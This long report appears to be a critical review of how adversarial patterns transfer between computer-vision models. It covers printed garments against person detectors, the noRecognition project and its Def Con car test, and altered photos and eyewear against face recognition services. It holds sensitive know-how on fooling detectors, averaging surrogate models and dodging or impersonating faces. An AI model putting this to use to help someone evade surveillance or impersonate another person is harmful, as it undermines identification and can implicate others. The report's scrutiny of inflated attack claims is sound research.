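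In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) took images of digits and, for each one, looked for as many mutually perpendicular directions as they could find in which a step of fixed length made the source model misclassify the image. With two small, fully connected networks as source and target, they found an average of about 44 directions per image, of which about 25 also worked on the target. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%.

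They also proved that at most $1/\alpha^2$ perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with the same gradient. For example, 44 perpendicular directions can't all have a cosine above about 0.15. Dozens of directions can therefore each fool the model despite being poorly aligned with its gradient, provided the step is long, so the evader doesn't need to find the target's best direction.

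Overlap was much smaller between two convolutional networks, then the standard type for vision, which scan a picture with small local filters. Of about 15 directions that worked on the source, only about 2 also worked on the target, although random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that, in the direction of an attack, a digit lay on average 1.64 units from the edge of the source model's correct region, and the other model's edge was only 0.32 units from that one. The attacks had a length of 5, so most of them crossed both edges. For the same reason, Demontis and colleagues push the score as far past the boundary as the allowed change permits instead of stopping once the surrogate fails. A coat design that lowers a public detector's score to 0.39, just below its threshold of 0.40, is therefore a poor candidate for transfer.

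None of this guarantees transfer. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of the digit data on which attacks did not transfer between linear and quadratic models, although both could be attacked directly.

### Fragile features in the training data

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed that separately trained models put the boundaries between labels in the same place because of the data they learn from. Training rewards any regularity that helps predict the label, including faint textures that people ignore or can't see. These textures do go with the label in the training pictures, but they are fragile, since a small change can remove or reverse them. Two models that learn from similar pictures will pick up many of the same fragile features, whatever their structure. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, credits this account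 with explaining why transfer occurs between different types of model.

Several findings fit this explanation. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* shows that two simple models trained on separate halves of a set of 3s and 7s ended up with similar weights. Szegedy and colleagues found that using different training images reduced transfer more than using different layer sizes did. The strongest evidence may be what Liu and colleagues call the same mistake effect. When two ImageNet models both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong label in 12% to 40% of cases, out of 999 possible wrong labels. Some of that agreement is coincidence, since the models labelled 7% to 15% of altered images "jigsaw puzzle", but coincidence would produce agreement in only about 2% of cases. If the changes merely damaged the pictures, the models would be unlikely to agree on the wrong label so often.

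Under this explanation, the evader's chances depend on the detector's training data. A detector trained mainly on public street photographs probably shares many of the weaknesses of public detectors. One trained on millions of frames from the vendor's own high-mounted cameras may have different weaknesses, and an evader cannot tell which kind they are walking past.

### Averaging several surrogates

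Liu and colleagues used four surrogates at once on the theory that an image which fools several models probably exploits something they have in common. The linear case shows how much this can help. Give every model, including the target, a list of weights of length 1, made of a shared part $c$ and a private part $p_i$:

$$w_i=c+p_i,\qquad |c|^2=0.3,\qquad |p_i|^2=0.7$$

The private parts are at right angles to $c$ and to one another, so any two models have a cosine of 0.3, as before. The evader averages $k$ surrogates. The shared part survives the averaging intact, but the private parts point in different directions and partly cancel, which leaves a squared length of $0.7/k$. Only the shared part overlaps with the target, so

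$$\cos(\bar w,w_{\text{target}})=\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.3+0.7/k}}$$

If every pair of models, including the target, has a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten surrogates instead of using one raises the correlation with the target from 0.30 to 0.49. Adding more surrogates can never raise it above $\sqrt{0.3}$, about 0.55, because even a perfect copy of what the models share lacks the part unique to the target.

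The assumption most likely to fail is that the private parts are independent. Public detectors are often trained on the same dataset, such as Microsoft COCO, so they may share weaknesses that the vendor's model does not have. Suppose the surrogates share a further part, with squared length 0.3, that is absent from the target, leaving 0.4 private to each. The formula becomes $0.3/\sqrt{0.6+0.4/k}$. The table gives the cosine with the target in both cases and how much longer the step must be than with white-box access.

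| Surrogates | Cosine, independent | Step length | Cosine, same dataset | Step length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 3.3 times | 0.30 | 3.3 times |
| 2 | 0.37 | 2.7 times | 0.34 | 3.0 times |
| 4 | 0.44 | 2.3 times | 0.36 | 2.8 times |
| 10 | 0.49 | 2.0 times | 0.38 | 2.7 times |
| Unlimited | 0.55 | 1.8 times | 0.39 | 2.6 times |

In the second case the evader may also overestimate how well a pattern will work on the target. The surrogates have a cosine of 0.6 with one another, so a pattern made on some of them will work well on the rest, but the cosine with the target is at most 0.39. By this calculation, ten detectors trained on one dataset help the evader about as much as two trained on unrelated datasets.

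The gains from averaging are larger than the linear case suggests. Liu and colleagues computed images against four of their five models and tested them on the fifth, which classified at most 6% of them correctly, even though the changes were smaller than those made with a single surrogate. When the images were designed to produce a chosen wrong label, the fifth model gave that label 11% to 46% of the time, up from at most 4% with one surrogate. When they took just one step along the averaged gradient, the fifth model still classified 19% to 26% of the images correctly, so the method needs many small steps, with the direction recomputed each time. But all five models were trained on ImageNet, so the test has the weakness described above. The Clarifai figures, a rise from 57% to 76%, are a better guide to what four surrogates add against someone else's model.

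### Why printed patterns behave differently

Most of these experiments slightly altered every pixel of a digital picture, whereas a coat changes only part of the picture, but by a lot. The same design also has to work in every frame.

Larger changes to an image help a pattern transfer. Szegedy and colleagues raised the misreading rate from 5.9% to 43% by enlarging their changes, and Liu and colleagues saw a similar jump. A pattern on a coat doesn't have to be hidden from people, so it can range from nearly black to nearly white, within what the printer can reproduce. Random patterns also have more effect at that strength.

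A pattern that covers a small area has to be strong. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that success depends on the size of the change combined with the share of the input that the attacker may use. If the limit is on how much any one pixel may change, the two multiply, so half the area needs twice the change. For example, if a change of 10 brightness levels out of 255 over the whole picture is enough, the same effect over a tenth of the picture takes 100 levels, which a printer can manage. Below about 4% of the picture, it would take more than the whole range from black to white. That 4% is not a limit for garments, because the experiments behind this rule used image classifiers and randomly chosen subspaces rather than patches of cloth. A person detector also depends mostly on the area around each person, where a coat's share is much larger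 than in the full frame.

Whether a pattern transfers also depends on where it is worn. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) shows that if everything the attacker can change lies at right angles to the target's gradient, no amount of change brings the input closer to failure. If a target detector found people mostly by their heads and shoulders, patterned trousers would hardly lower its score, however well they worked on a surrogate that relied on legs. The evader can't check this without access to the target, but covering more of the body reduces the risk.

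The same design also has to work in every view. Expectation Over Transformation, described earlier, averages over angles, sizes and lighting much as the ensemble averages over models. The design keeps only what works in most views, so it is weaker in any one view than a pattern made just for that view. The averaging may also remove some detail that exploits quirks of the surrogate, which would help transfer, though it is hard to say how much. Creases widen the range of views further, since a folded sleeve bends the pattern differently in every frame.

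### Newer models

Much of the early evidence comes from convolutional networks, but many current systems use transformers, which divide a picture into a grid of squares and relate every square to all the others. In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) tested how well faint digital changes computed on VGG16, an old convolutional model, carry over to both types of network.

Nakka and Alahi started from a weakness in earlier methods that train a generator, a network that turns any photograph into an altered one. One such generator left about 83% of the 512 neurons in the attacked layer largely undisturbed. The neurons it disturbed responded to much the same circular texture, so the attack's success depended on whether the target relied on that texture. They instead trained a separate generator against each neuron and kept the 40 whose changes carried over best to another convolutional model. They counted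 an attack as successful whenever the target's label for an image changed.

| Target models | Best earlier method, one try | NAT, one try | NAT, any of ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional | 71.5% | 84.0% | 93.9% |
| 7 transformers | 18.9% | 25.0% | 44.9% |

The method improves transfer to both types, but the gap between them remains wide. An evader whose surrogates are all convolutional should expect much less transfer to a transformer. The one-try column is the relevant one for someone on a watchlist, because being recognized once can be enough to get them stopped.

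The gap may partly reflect the choice of surrogate. *Vision Transformers* (Cools, Maathuis and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which attacks adapted to how transformers relate the squares they divide a picture into carry over well between transformers. An evader who doesn't know the target's type would then want surrogates of both types.

Cools and colleagues' own experiments are closer to surveillance, because their patches are meant to make a classifier label a person as "not a person". They report success on 40.04% to 99.97% of pictures of people, depending on which of four transformers they attacked. From their description of the method, they appear to have optimized a separate patch on each transformer. They present the results as transfer from convolutional models, but this would show only that a technique developed for one type of model works on the other when the attacker has white-box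 access, not that a pattern transfers. The nearest thing to transfer in the paper is one picture, in which a patch made for one Google transformer lowered another's probability for "person" from 99.35% to 30.28%.

The study also doesn't compare those rates with rates for random patches, a test the researchers leave to future work. The comparison matters because the patches covered 30% to 60% of each picture, enough to hide much of a person whatever was on them. The tests were digital, with the patches placed at random. The lowest rate, 40.04%, came from a transformer pretrained on a much larger set of pictures than a nearly identical model that failed 66.40% of the time. A vendor that starts from a model with broader training may therefore have an advantage before it collects any garments.

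The evidence here for large vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, is indirect, because neither Nakka and Alahi nor Cools and colleagues attacked one. A developer can build such a model around a public image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers. One well-known encoder is CLIP, which is trained to match pictures with their captions. Cools and colleagues cite an attack called AdvCLIP in which one patch disrupted every task built on the same CLIP encoder. If a vendor used a public encoder unchanged, the evader would have white-box access to the first stage of the target and would need transfer only for the later stages. Further training on the vendor's own pictures would make the encoder differ from the public copy, and the evader could not tell by how much.

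## How well patterns carry over between person detectors

Outsiders can't measure how closely a vendor's detector resembles a public one, so researchers measure transfer between detectors they can run themselves. They make a pattern using one detector, put it on pictures of people and count how many people another detector misses. The published figures range from under 2% to 87%. Most of that variation comes from which two detectors the researchers paired, and some comes from the pictures, the threshold and what they counted as a miss.

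### Old patterns on new detectors

After Thys and colleagues' cardboard sign, a team from Northeastern University, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab printed a T-shirt with a pattern designed to keep working as the cloth folds. Biometric Update describes a filmed test in which the wearer walked straight towards an iPhone 7 Plus for five to ten seconds, alone or beside someone in an ordinary shirt. YOLOv2 missed the wearer 63% of the time and Faster R-CNN, another public detector, 52%. These figures measure transfer only if the team used the same print against both detectors. If it made a separate print for each, both are white-box results.

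Huang and colleagues later compared seven earlier designs in a single test. The design they call AdvPatch appears to be the pattern of Thys and colleagues, and the one they call AdvTshirt appears to be the shirt just described. For each design, they put the pattern its makers had released for YOLOv2 on the same three-dimensional figures and rendered the figures against roadside backgrounds. As controls, they also dressed the figures in plain and random-noise garments. The table gives the share of people each detector missed for some of these garments and for Huang and colleagues' own pattern, AdvSerial. For the three newest detectors, they report the share detected, so the table shows 100% minus that figure.

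| Garment | YOLOv2 (2017) | Faster R-CNN (2016) | YOLOv8n (2023) | YOLOv10n (2024) | YOLOv12n (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 16.95% | 5.52% | – | – | – |
| Random noise | 14.29% | 6.29% | – | – | – |
| AdvPatch | 52.57% | 25.71% | 8.00% | 3.35% | 4.57% |
| AdvTshirt | 50.48% | 24.57% | 4.38% | 7.17% | 2.86% |
| NatPatch | 69.14% | 27.43% | 1.71% | 3.03% | 1.71% |
| AdvReal | 54.10% | 30.29% | 17.14% | 14.12% | 7.43% |
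| AdvSerial | 89.71% | 79.24% | 36.19% | 32.95% | 7.62% |

YOLOv2 missed one in six figures wearing a plain white garment, so about 36 of AdvPatch's 53 percentage points come from the pattern. Subtracting the white-garment baseline on Faster R-CNN leaves about 20 points, so a little over half of the effect carried over to a detector of the same age but a different design. Almost none of it carried over to newer detectors. YOLOv2 missed a person wearing NatPatch, a design meant to look like ordinary clothing, in more than two-thirds of pictures, while YOLOv8n found them in more than 98%.

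A shirt printed with one of the older patterns would thus work on a detector from 2017 but on few of its successors. The test may put the older designs at a slight disadvantage, because Huang and colleagues took the backgrounds from the collection they had used to make AdvSerial, and they targeted high-mounted cameras while most earlier designs assumed a view from the street. But the older designs did well on YOLOv2 in the same kind of picture, so the camera angle can't explain why they failed on YOLOv8n.

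Huang and colleagues describe 3,696 test pictures per garment, but every rate in the YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN columns is a whole number of 525ths (89.71% is 471 out of 525). This suggests that the rates were calculated from 525 cases. That is enough to support the large differences in the table, but the two-point gap between AdvPatch and AdvTshirt could be chance.

### Within a family and across families

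Detectors fall into families by how they work. YOLO models predict all their boxes in one pass over the picture. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object, then examines each one. D-DETR is built on a transformer. Huang and colleagues made separate patterns on models from all three families and tested each pattern on the other models, again with rendered figures.

| Pattern made on | Tested on | People missed |
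|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87.05% |
| D-DETR | YOLO models | 74.10% to 74.67% |
| YOLO models | D-DETR | 16.19% to 61.90% |
| YOLO models | Faster R-CNN | 3.81% to 29.90% |

Transfer was strongest within the YOLO family and weakest from YOLO to Faster R-CNN. The lowest YOLO-to-Faster R-CNN result was below the 5.52% that a plain white garment achieved on the same detector, so at least one of the YOLO patterns gave its wearer no advantage there.

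Huang and colleagues explain the table by arguing that a pattern exploits the way its own detector family finds people, and that a detector with a different final stage and training objective doesn't share the weakness. That fits the first and last rows but doesn't easily explain the middle two. In the linear case described earlier, similarity is the same in both directions, because the cosine between two models' weights doesn't depend on which one is the target. If similarity were all that mattered, D-DETR patterns should do about as badly on YOLO as YOLO patterns do on D-DETR, but they do much better.

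The other factor in the formula, how sensitive the target is to any change, would produce this kind of lopsidedness. The results for plain garments support this explanation, since YOLOv2 missed people in plain white three times as often as Faster R-CNN did, even with no attack. Some of the transfer "within a family" may occur because the target is so fragile that almost any pattern can fool it.

Huang and colleagues suggest that heavier models, which do more calculation per picture, generally resist better. Their table partly supports this, since Faster R-CNN does about 32 times as much calculation as YOLOv2. YOLOv12n is an exception, because it does roughly as much calculation as YOLOv2 but still detected 92.38% of the people wearing a pattern made on YOLOv2. The two detectors share the YOLO name but work rather differently, as YOLOv12n's main network relies on attention, the mechanism transformers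 use to relate parts of a picture. An evader would therefore learn little from a vendor's statement that its cameras run "a YOLO model".

The study's results for Faster R-CNN are also inconsistent. In the comparison of garments, AdvSerial made on YOLOv2 hides people from Faster R-CNN in 79.24% of cases, but in the cross-family test, no pattern made on a YOLO model gets above 29.90%. Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The lower range is safer to rely on until someone repeats the test, because the seven older designs also scored between about 20% and 30%.

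Even the weak results in the table may overstate an evader's chances, because all the detectors were trained on Microsoft COCO. If a vendor trained Faster R-CNN on its own street footage, its detector would differ from the evader's surrogate in training data as well as architecture.

### A study that finds transfer everywhere

A second recent study had results much more favorable to evaders. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) made square patches using each of eight detectors and tested every patch on all eight. Most earlier attacks lower only the detector's confidence, and Yan and colleagues argue that the rest of the detector can then compensate. Their patches also shift the boxes and interfere with the last step, in which the software deletes duplicate boxes around one person.

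The table gives each detector's mean average precision after the attack, measured on INRIA, a standard collection of pedestrian photographs. This score falls when a detector misses people, draws false boxes or puts a box in the wrong place. The truth for each detector is its own output on the unaltered pictures, so every detector starts at 100%, and a lower score is better for the evader.

| Target | Patch made on the target | Patches made on the seven others |
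|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.89% | 0.08% to 1.15% |
| YOLOv5 | 6.19% | 4.99% to 10.86% |
| YOLOv8 | 7.42% | 12.35% to 20.67% |
| YOLOv9 | 6.95% | 14.83% to 25.68% |
| Faster R-CNN | 28.40% | 32.21% to 44.25% |

The paper's headings and text disagree about which detectors were the targets. This table follows the text, because the headings would imply that a patch made on YOLOv2 damages YOLOv9 far more than a patch made on YOLOv9 itself does, which is hard to believe.

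The choice of surrogate hardly matters on YOLOv2, which again suggests that this detector is too easily fooled to show which patches transfer well. On YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, patches trained on other detectors left scores roughly two to three times as high as a direct attack did. Detector family is again a poor guide to transfer, since the patch that transferred best to YOLOv9 came from Faster R-CNN. Huang and colleagues saw YOLO patterns mostly fail on Faster R-CNN, but Yan and colleagues' YOLO patches did more than three quarters as much damage there as a direct attack.

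Several differences could explain this. Yan and colleagues pasted flat patches onto photographs, while Huang and colleagues rendered clothing on moving figures seen from above. Yan and colleagues also do not describe testing a plain patch of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from covering part of the body. Covering could account for some of the drop even with the weakest of five earlier attacks they tried, which cut the score to between 48.62% and 64.21%.

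The choice of measure probably matters most. Yan and colleagues averaged scores over several standards for how closely a box must fit the person, and they designed their patches to spoil that fit. A detector that finds the person but draws the box too wide loses points under the stricter standards, even though a loose box is still a detection to a tracker or a guard watching the screen. The low scores therefore show that the patches disturb every detector in the test, but they overstate how often a wearer would disappear.

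### What researchers count as a miss

A strict requirement for how closely the predicted box fits the person can produce a very high attack success rate by itself. Researchers measure the fit as intersection over union, which is the area the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the total area the two cover. A value of 1 means the boxes coincide. Huang and colleagues usually require more than 0.5 for a detection to count, but also report results at other thresholds. When they required 0.9, a plain white garment "defeated" YOLOv2 in 98.86% of cases and Faster R-CNN in 72.29%, because the detectors had found most of these people but had drawn their boxes a little off.

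The confidence threshold works in a similar way. Huang and colleagues counted anyone who scored 0.5 or less as missed. Thys and colleagues used 0.4, and Bill Swearingen's noRecognition project uses 0.25. A wearer who scores 0.35 has evaded the detector under the first two thresholds but not the third, so a higher threshold makes the pattern look more effective.

Detectors miss some people even without a pattern, so a pattern's effect has to be measured against that baseline. In one test, Huang and colleagues simulated people in different weather with the camera looking steeply down. Without a pattern, the detector missed 5.56% of them on a sunny day and 30.56% on a clear night. With a pattern made on YOLOv5, it missed 34.58% by day and 66.67% by night. The pattern itself added 29 percentage points by day and 36 by night, so darkness accounts for most of the difference between the two miss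 rates with the pattern.

An even clearer case is Sparse4D-v3, a detector for self-driving cars that combines several cameras and successive frames. It missed 36.01% of people wearing no pattern, so two of the older designs, with success rates of 36.21%, had almost no effect. AdvSerial reached 65.84%, about 30 points above the baseline, and AdvTshirt, one of the oldest designs in the test, reached 64.61%. So the ranking of patterns on one kind of detector does not carry over reliably to another kind either.

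### On film

Tests with rendered figures and pasted patches leave out the effects of printing, cloth and the camera lens. Huang and colleagues filmed printed garments with a Hikvision surveillance camera, mounted 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors. They ran the public detectors on the footage, so the result is not evidence about Hikvision's own recognition software.

In ten videos, five indoors and five outdoors, people wore a garment with a pattern made on YOLOv5n. The detector found them 8.73% of the time when they stood still and 35.63% when they walked, against 100% in ordinary clothing. The pattern works less well on walkers because their arms swing across it and their moving limbs give the detector more cues. The main figures for these tests are for YOLOv5, so the surrogate and the target appear to have been the same model, which would make the walking result a best case.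 How often a camera must detect someone before it matters is a separate question, which depends on how the misses are spread along the walk.

The walk towards and away from the camera is more informative about transfer. Huang and colleagues recorded a person between 5 and 30 metres away and ran five detectors on the footage. YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 mostly gave the wearer less than 0.5 confidence, and YOLOv5 detected them only occasionally. Faster R-CNN and D-DETR did better at close range but weakened with distance. This is the order one would expect from the rendered tests, though the paper doesn't specify whether the person wore the same garment for every detector.

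Filming real people also showed that the simulation was wrong in places. In simulation, AdvSerial succeeded in at least 95% of frames with the camera behind the figure. When the researchers filmed people from all sides at 3 metres, the patterns for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 worked from most directions but almost never from a few angles behind the wearer.

Yan and colleagues printed their patch at 24 by 24 centimetres and filmed it at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and from 30 degrees to either side, with 20 trials for each combination. They report high success rates and call these distances near, medium and far for surveillance, though a camera on a pole is never as close as half a metre to a person's chest. On the Hikvision camera, which spreads 1,920 pixels over a field of view of 87.6 degrees, a 24-centimetre patch is about 160 pixels wide at 1.5 metres, 16 at 15 metres and 8 at 30. If the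 software then shrinks the frame to 416 pixels across, the size Huang and colleagues used, the patch at 30 metres is less than 2 pixels wide, which is too small to preserve any design. Large repeated shapes covering a garment would stay recognisable at greater distances, but short-range trials of a small patch can't show how much greater.

### noRecognition

The best-known attempt to make one pattern work on many detectors is noRecognition, which comes from outside the universities. Swearingen spent about a year building the system behind it, which generates patterns, tests them against detection software and revises them. According to Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026), the system covered ten models in June 2026, and testing printed fabric with physical cameras was still a goal. By August, it covered eleven models and had run 31.7 million digital tests.

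hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a summary of the project on an amateur radio blog, lists five person detectors among the eleven models, along with four models that find faces and two that identify them. Press accounts connect the models with Flock's number plate readers, Axon's body cameras and Clearview AI. TechSpot describes them most carefully, as open-source software used in systems associated with those names. If the blog's list is right, ten of the eleven are public models, and a result "against Clearview" was obtained on a public model of a similar kind.

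The exception is the eleventh, a person detector that someone extracted from a deployed camera. The project's best published result against it is 148 misses in 240 tests, or 61.7%, compared with 90% against the public detector YOLOv5. Assodigitale, an Italian news site, reports that in these tests the project simulated both printing and filming, had full access to the weights, and counted a person as missed when the score fell below 0.25.

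That threshold is strict for this field, so the figures are more impressive than the same numbers at 0.5 would be. According to the blog, the project also tests its patterns on people it did not use to make them, and compares each pattern with a plain black garment covering the same area. Few academic studies do both. But the 148 misses out of 240 are a raw count, from which the black garment's misses still have to be subtracted. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 55% to 68% for the raw miss rate, and the range is wider if the 240 tests reused a handful of people.

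More importantly for an evader without access, neither figure measures transfer. Both are white-box results on simulated pictures, and the camera's detector still found the wearer in 92 of 240 cases even though the project could read its weights. The blog labels that detector "f-YOLOv5", which suggests that the vendor started from the public model. If so, the most useful result the project could publish is how well a pattern made on public YOLOv5 works against the vendor's version, which none of the coverage reports.

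Swearingen describes transfer as the unsolved part. Beating a single model is "a solved problem for me," he told Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), adding that he is now looking for one pattern that works across many models. TechSpot's statement that the project has patterns able to defeat all eleven models is compatible with this if it means that different patterns defeat different models. No single pattern has beaten all eleven, which is expected given the limit on averaging surrogates described earlier. The eleven models also do different jobs, and a pattern that suppresses the outline of a body may not affect a model that compares faces.

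### The car at Def Con

On 7 August 2026 Swearingen took the project to Def Con, a security conference in Las Vegas. With Donut Media, a YouTube channel about cars, he covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. TechSpot reports that he told TechCrunch, "We proved it was effective." According to the project, the camera kept its video of the car but raised no alert. Centrum.cz's Czech article *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* adds that, according to Swearingen, the software drew no box around the car.

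Unlike the academic studies above, this was a physical test on a real commercial camera, but it was only a single test. A camera that detected the wrapped car 95% of the time would still miss it on one pass in twenty, so the demonstration can't rule out a camera that nearly always succeeds. The accounts also don't describe a run by the same car without the wrap, which would have shown whether the camera was working and whether it would have detected a plain Yaris in that spot.

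Centrum.cz notes that nobody has published raw logs, a complete video or an independent audit, and Assodigitale also reports that the camera's alert logs are unpublished. Donut Media planned to release a video, but it helped prepare the car, and roadside footage, unlike the logs, would not show what the software recorded. Tsui found that the project's own material explains little about how and why the patterns work.

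The test also involved a car, a Yaris with a printed wrap. The camera's software learns cars and people from different pictures, and a car wrap is a different object from a T-shirt. A buyer of the clothing can infer from the car test only that the project can sometimes make a printed pattern work outdoors.

noRecognition nevertheless sells clothing. A crowdfunding campaign that sought $5,000 raised more than $40,000 for T-shirts, sweatshirts and neck gaiters, made in runs of 50 with a separate pattern for each buyer. The project keeps its strongest patterns off its website so that camera companies cannot train their models on them. This is sensible if operators do gain an advantage by collecting patterns, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the best results. Because each garment has its own pattern, the published rates were measured on patterns other than the buyer's. The buyer would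 need the rate for their own shirt, measured on a detector the project did not use to make it.

### Tests on a running system

None of the studies described here tested a printed garment against an operator's working person detector at the operator's own threshold. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues cite such a test, and the coverage of noRecognition mentions none. A vendor or police force may have run one, but would have reasons to keep the results private, since publishing them would reveal a weakness if the detector missed the wearer and show pattern makers what to change if it didn't.

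The Mozilla Foundation's review, described earlier, comes nearest because it was independent and used commercial garments. But it involved one wearer and a home camera, and its results could be due to the printed pattern, the cut of the clothes, the lighting or the camera's ordinary misses.

A better test could use existing technology. Several people would each walk past the installed camera many times, at the distances where it normally works, wearing the patterned garment on some walks and a plain one of the same cut and similar brightness on others. The garment's designer would have had no contact with the system. The operator would supply the score for every frame so that the researchers could report results at any threshold. Police forces already run such trials of live face recognition with their own staff. A trial of person detection would mostly need an operator willing to let someone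 else publish the results.

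## How well evasion carries over between face recognition systems

A coat that hides its wearer from a person detector leaves the face uncovered, so software that looks directly for faces can still analyze it. Evading face recognition is also a different problem because the system measures how close a new face is to stored ones, while a person detector compares one score with one threshold. The evader can see neither the stored faces nor the threshold that decides a match.

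Wenger and colleagues sort tools against face recognition by the stage they attack: collecting photographs, preparing them (which includes finding the face), training the feature extractor, building the gallery, or matching a new face against it. A pattern worn in front of a camera can attack preparation, so that the software doesn't find a face, or matching, so that it finds the face but doesn't link it to the right record. Photo-altering tools such as Fawkes and LowKey attack the gallery. An attack on matching works even if ordinary photographs of the person are already online, but the person has to wear the pattern wherever there might be a camera.

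### Falling below the threshold and matching someone else

Many systems measure the similarity of two faces by the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

Photographs of unrelated people usually have a similarity near 0. Suppose a woman on a watchlist has a similarity of 0.72 with her own stored photograph and 0.05 with that of another listed woman. When she faces the camera in glasses with a pattern computed on a surrogate model, the first figure falls to 0.35 and the second rises to 0.28.

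| Operator's threshold | Matches her own record (0.35)? | Matches the other woman's record (0.28)? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | No | No |
| 0.30 | Yes | No |
| 0.25 | Yes | Yes |

The glasses let her evade the system at a threshold of 0.40, but at 0.30 they fail and an officer gets an alert with her photograph. A lower threshold makes it harder to avoid a match and easier to match another person. Even at 0.25, she would pass for the other woman only at a lock that stores just the other woman's face. A watchlist search would still identify her correctly, because it reports the nearest record, which is her own.

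Identification searches a gallery of many people for a match, while verification compares a face with one stored record, as a phone does. Wenger and colleagues leave verification out of their survey because people normally consent to it. Many transfer experiments use verification, so their results apply more directly to a locked phone than to a police camera.

Dodging is easier than impersonation, but in this example they require nearly the same change. The woman's list has a similarity of 0.72 to her own record, which is an angle of 44 degrees, and 0.05 to the other record, which is 87 degrees. The threshold of 0.40 is 66 degrees. To dodge, she must turn her list at least 22 degrees away from her own record. To impersonate, she must turn it at least 21 degrees towards the other one.

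Impersonation needs a more accurate turn than dodging does. The lists are long, so a turn in a random direction is almost exactly at right angles to both records, and a turn of $\theta$ degrees multiplies her similarity to each of them by about $\cos\theta$. A random turn of 56 degrees reduces 0.72 to 0.40, which is enough to dodge, and 0.05 to 0.03. No random turn of any size makes her match the other woman. A pattern made on a surrogate keeps only part of its intended direction on another system, and only impersonation depends on that direction. The Clarifai tests described earlier showed the same imbalance between dodging and impersonation.

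A dodger loses some of her advantage over an impersonator because she can't see the operator's gallery. If the operator holds three photographs of her, taken in different years and light, her match score has to fall below the threshold for all three. An impersonator usually knows whose face to imitate and often has a picture of it.

### Altered photographs sent to commercial services

Services such as Face++ and Aliyun compare two uploaded photographs and return a similarity score. Researchers use public face models to compute an alteration to a photograph, upload the result and read the score. This is the easiest of the three settings for the evader because the researchers choose the service and nobody has to stand in front of a camera.

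*SAP-DIFF* (2025) gives separate success rates, apparently for impersonation, for three services. The researchers first computed patches on one surrogate, the public model FaceNet, and then on several surrogates together.

| Service | One surrogate | Several surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| iFLYTEK | 6% | 19.5% |
| Aliyun | 0% | 5.5% |

All the rates are multiples of 0.5%, which would fit 200 attempts per service. If so, the true rate behind the 0% could be as high as about 1.5%, and the gap between Face++ and the other two is much too large to be due to chance.

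The researchers suspect that Face++ uses a model similar in structure to some of their surrogates. If they are right, the evader's success there depended on a similarity that nobody outside the company could have confirmed beforehand. The success rate with several surrogates averages about 33% over the three services, but no single service was close to that figure, so an evader who knows only that the system uses a commercial service can't tell whether to expect 75% or 5%.

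Two studies that use a different measure, average similarity, report results that seem more favourable to evaders. *Adv-CPG* (2025) describes a way to generate portraits that software is meant to match to a chosen stranger. The researchers uploaded 100 pictures from each of two public collections, and the average similarity to the stranger was about 77.5 out of 100 on Face++ and 63.0 on Aliyun. *Flux-Guard* (2026) reports consistently high averages on the same two services.

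An average similarity score doesn't show how many pictures pass. With a threshold of 80, an average of 77.5 could mean that every picture scores 77.5 and none passes, or that half score 95, half score 60, and half pass. The two services may also scale their 100-point scores differently, so the figures don't establish that Aliyun is harder to fool, although *SAP-DIFF* suggests that it is.

Both teams present their method as privacy protection, but on the commercial services they measured how similar each altered picture was to the stranger. That is the wrong measure for privacy, because the owner needs to know whether the picture still matches the owner. A picture can match both people. If their lists are at right angles, a list halfway between them has a similarity of about 0.71 to each, well above the thresholds in the example. A person who relied on such a picture could be matched under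 two names.

The evidence on Amazon and Tencent is older. Wenger and colleagues surveyed 30 tools and found that 12 had been tested against at least one real-world system. Three of the 12 were tested only on public YOLO detectors, and the other nine on services from Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent or Face++. Two teams used Tencent's service, in 2019 and 2021. Three tools were tested on Amazon's, but two of them, Fawkes and LowKey, attack the gallery of reference photos.

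In early work on printed eyeglass frames, Sharif and colleagues made Face++ mistake the wearer for another person in 100% of tests, according to Biometric Update's *CMU researchers develop glasses that dupe facial recognition*. They had edited the glasses onto photographs for these tests. The figure doesn't measure transfer, because they used Face++'s outputs to design the glasses.

A high success rate can also describe the surrogate rather than the target. In *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025), the success rate on the surrogate is always 100%. The researchers used one small face model, MobileFace, to make faint changes to photographs, then tested the photographs on three other networks. They counted dodging and impersonation separately, and a combined rate would have hidden the difference between the two goals.

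All the success rates and averages in this setting come from teams testing their own attacks, not from independent re-tests. *SAP-DIFF*'s results with one surrogate partly contradict the more optimistic results, since two of the same services resisted almost completely. The comparison is inexact because a patch covers only part of a face, while *Adv-CPG* changes the whole portrait.

### Patterns worn on the face

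A worn pattern has to keep working after it is printed, under real lighting and as the head moves, and it can change only the part of the face it covers. Wenger and colleagues list six tools for the matching stage that people wear or project onto the face, including make-up, glasses, a sticker on a hat, and visible or infrared light. Two of the six require white-box access. The glasses are the only tool of the six for which the survey names a commercial target, and that test used edited photographs.

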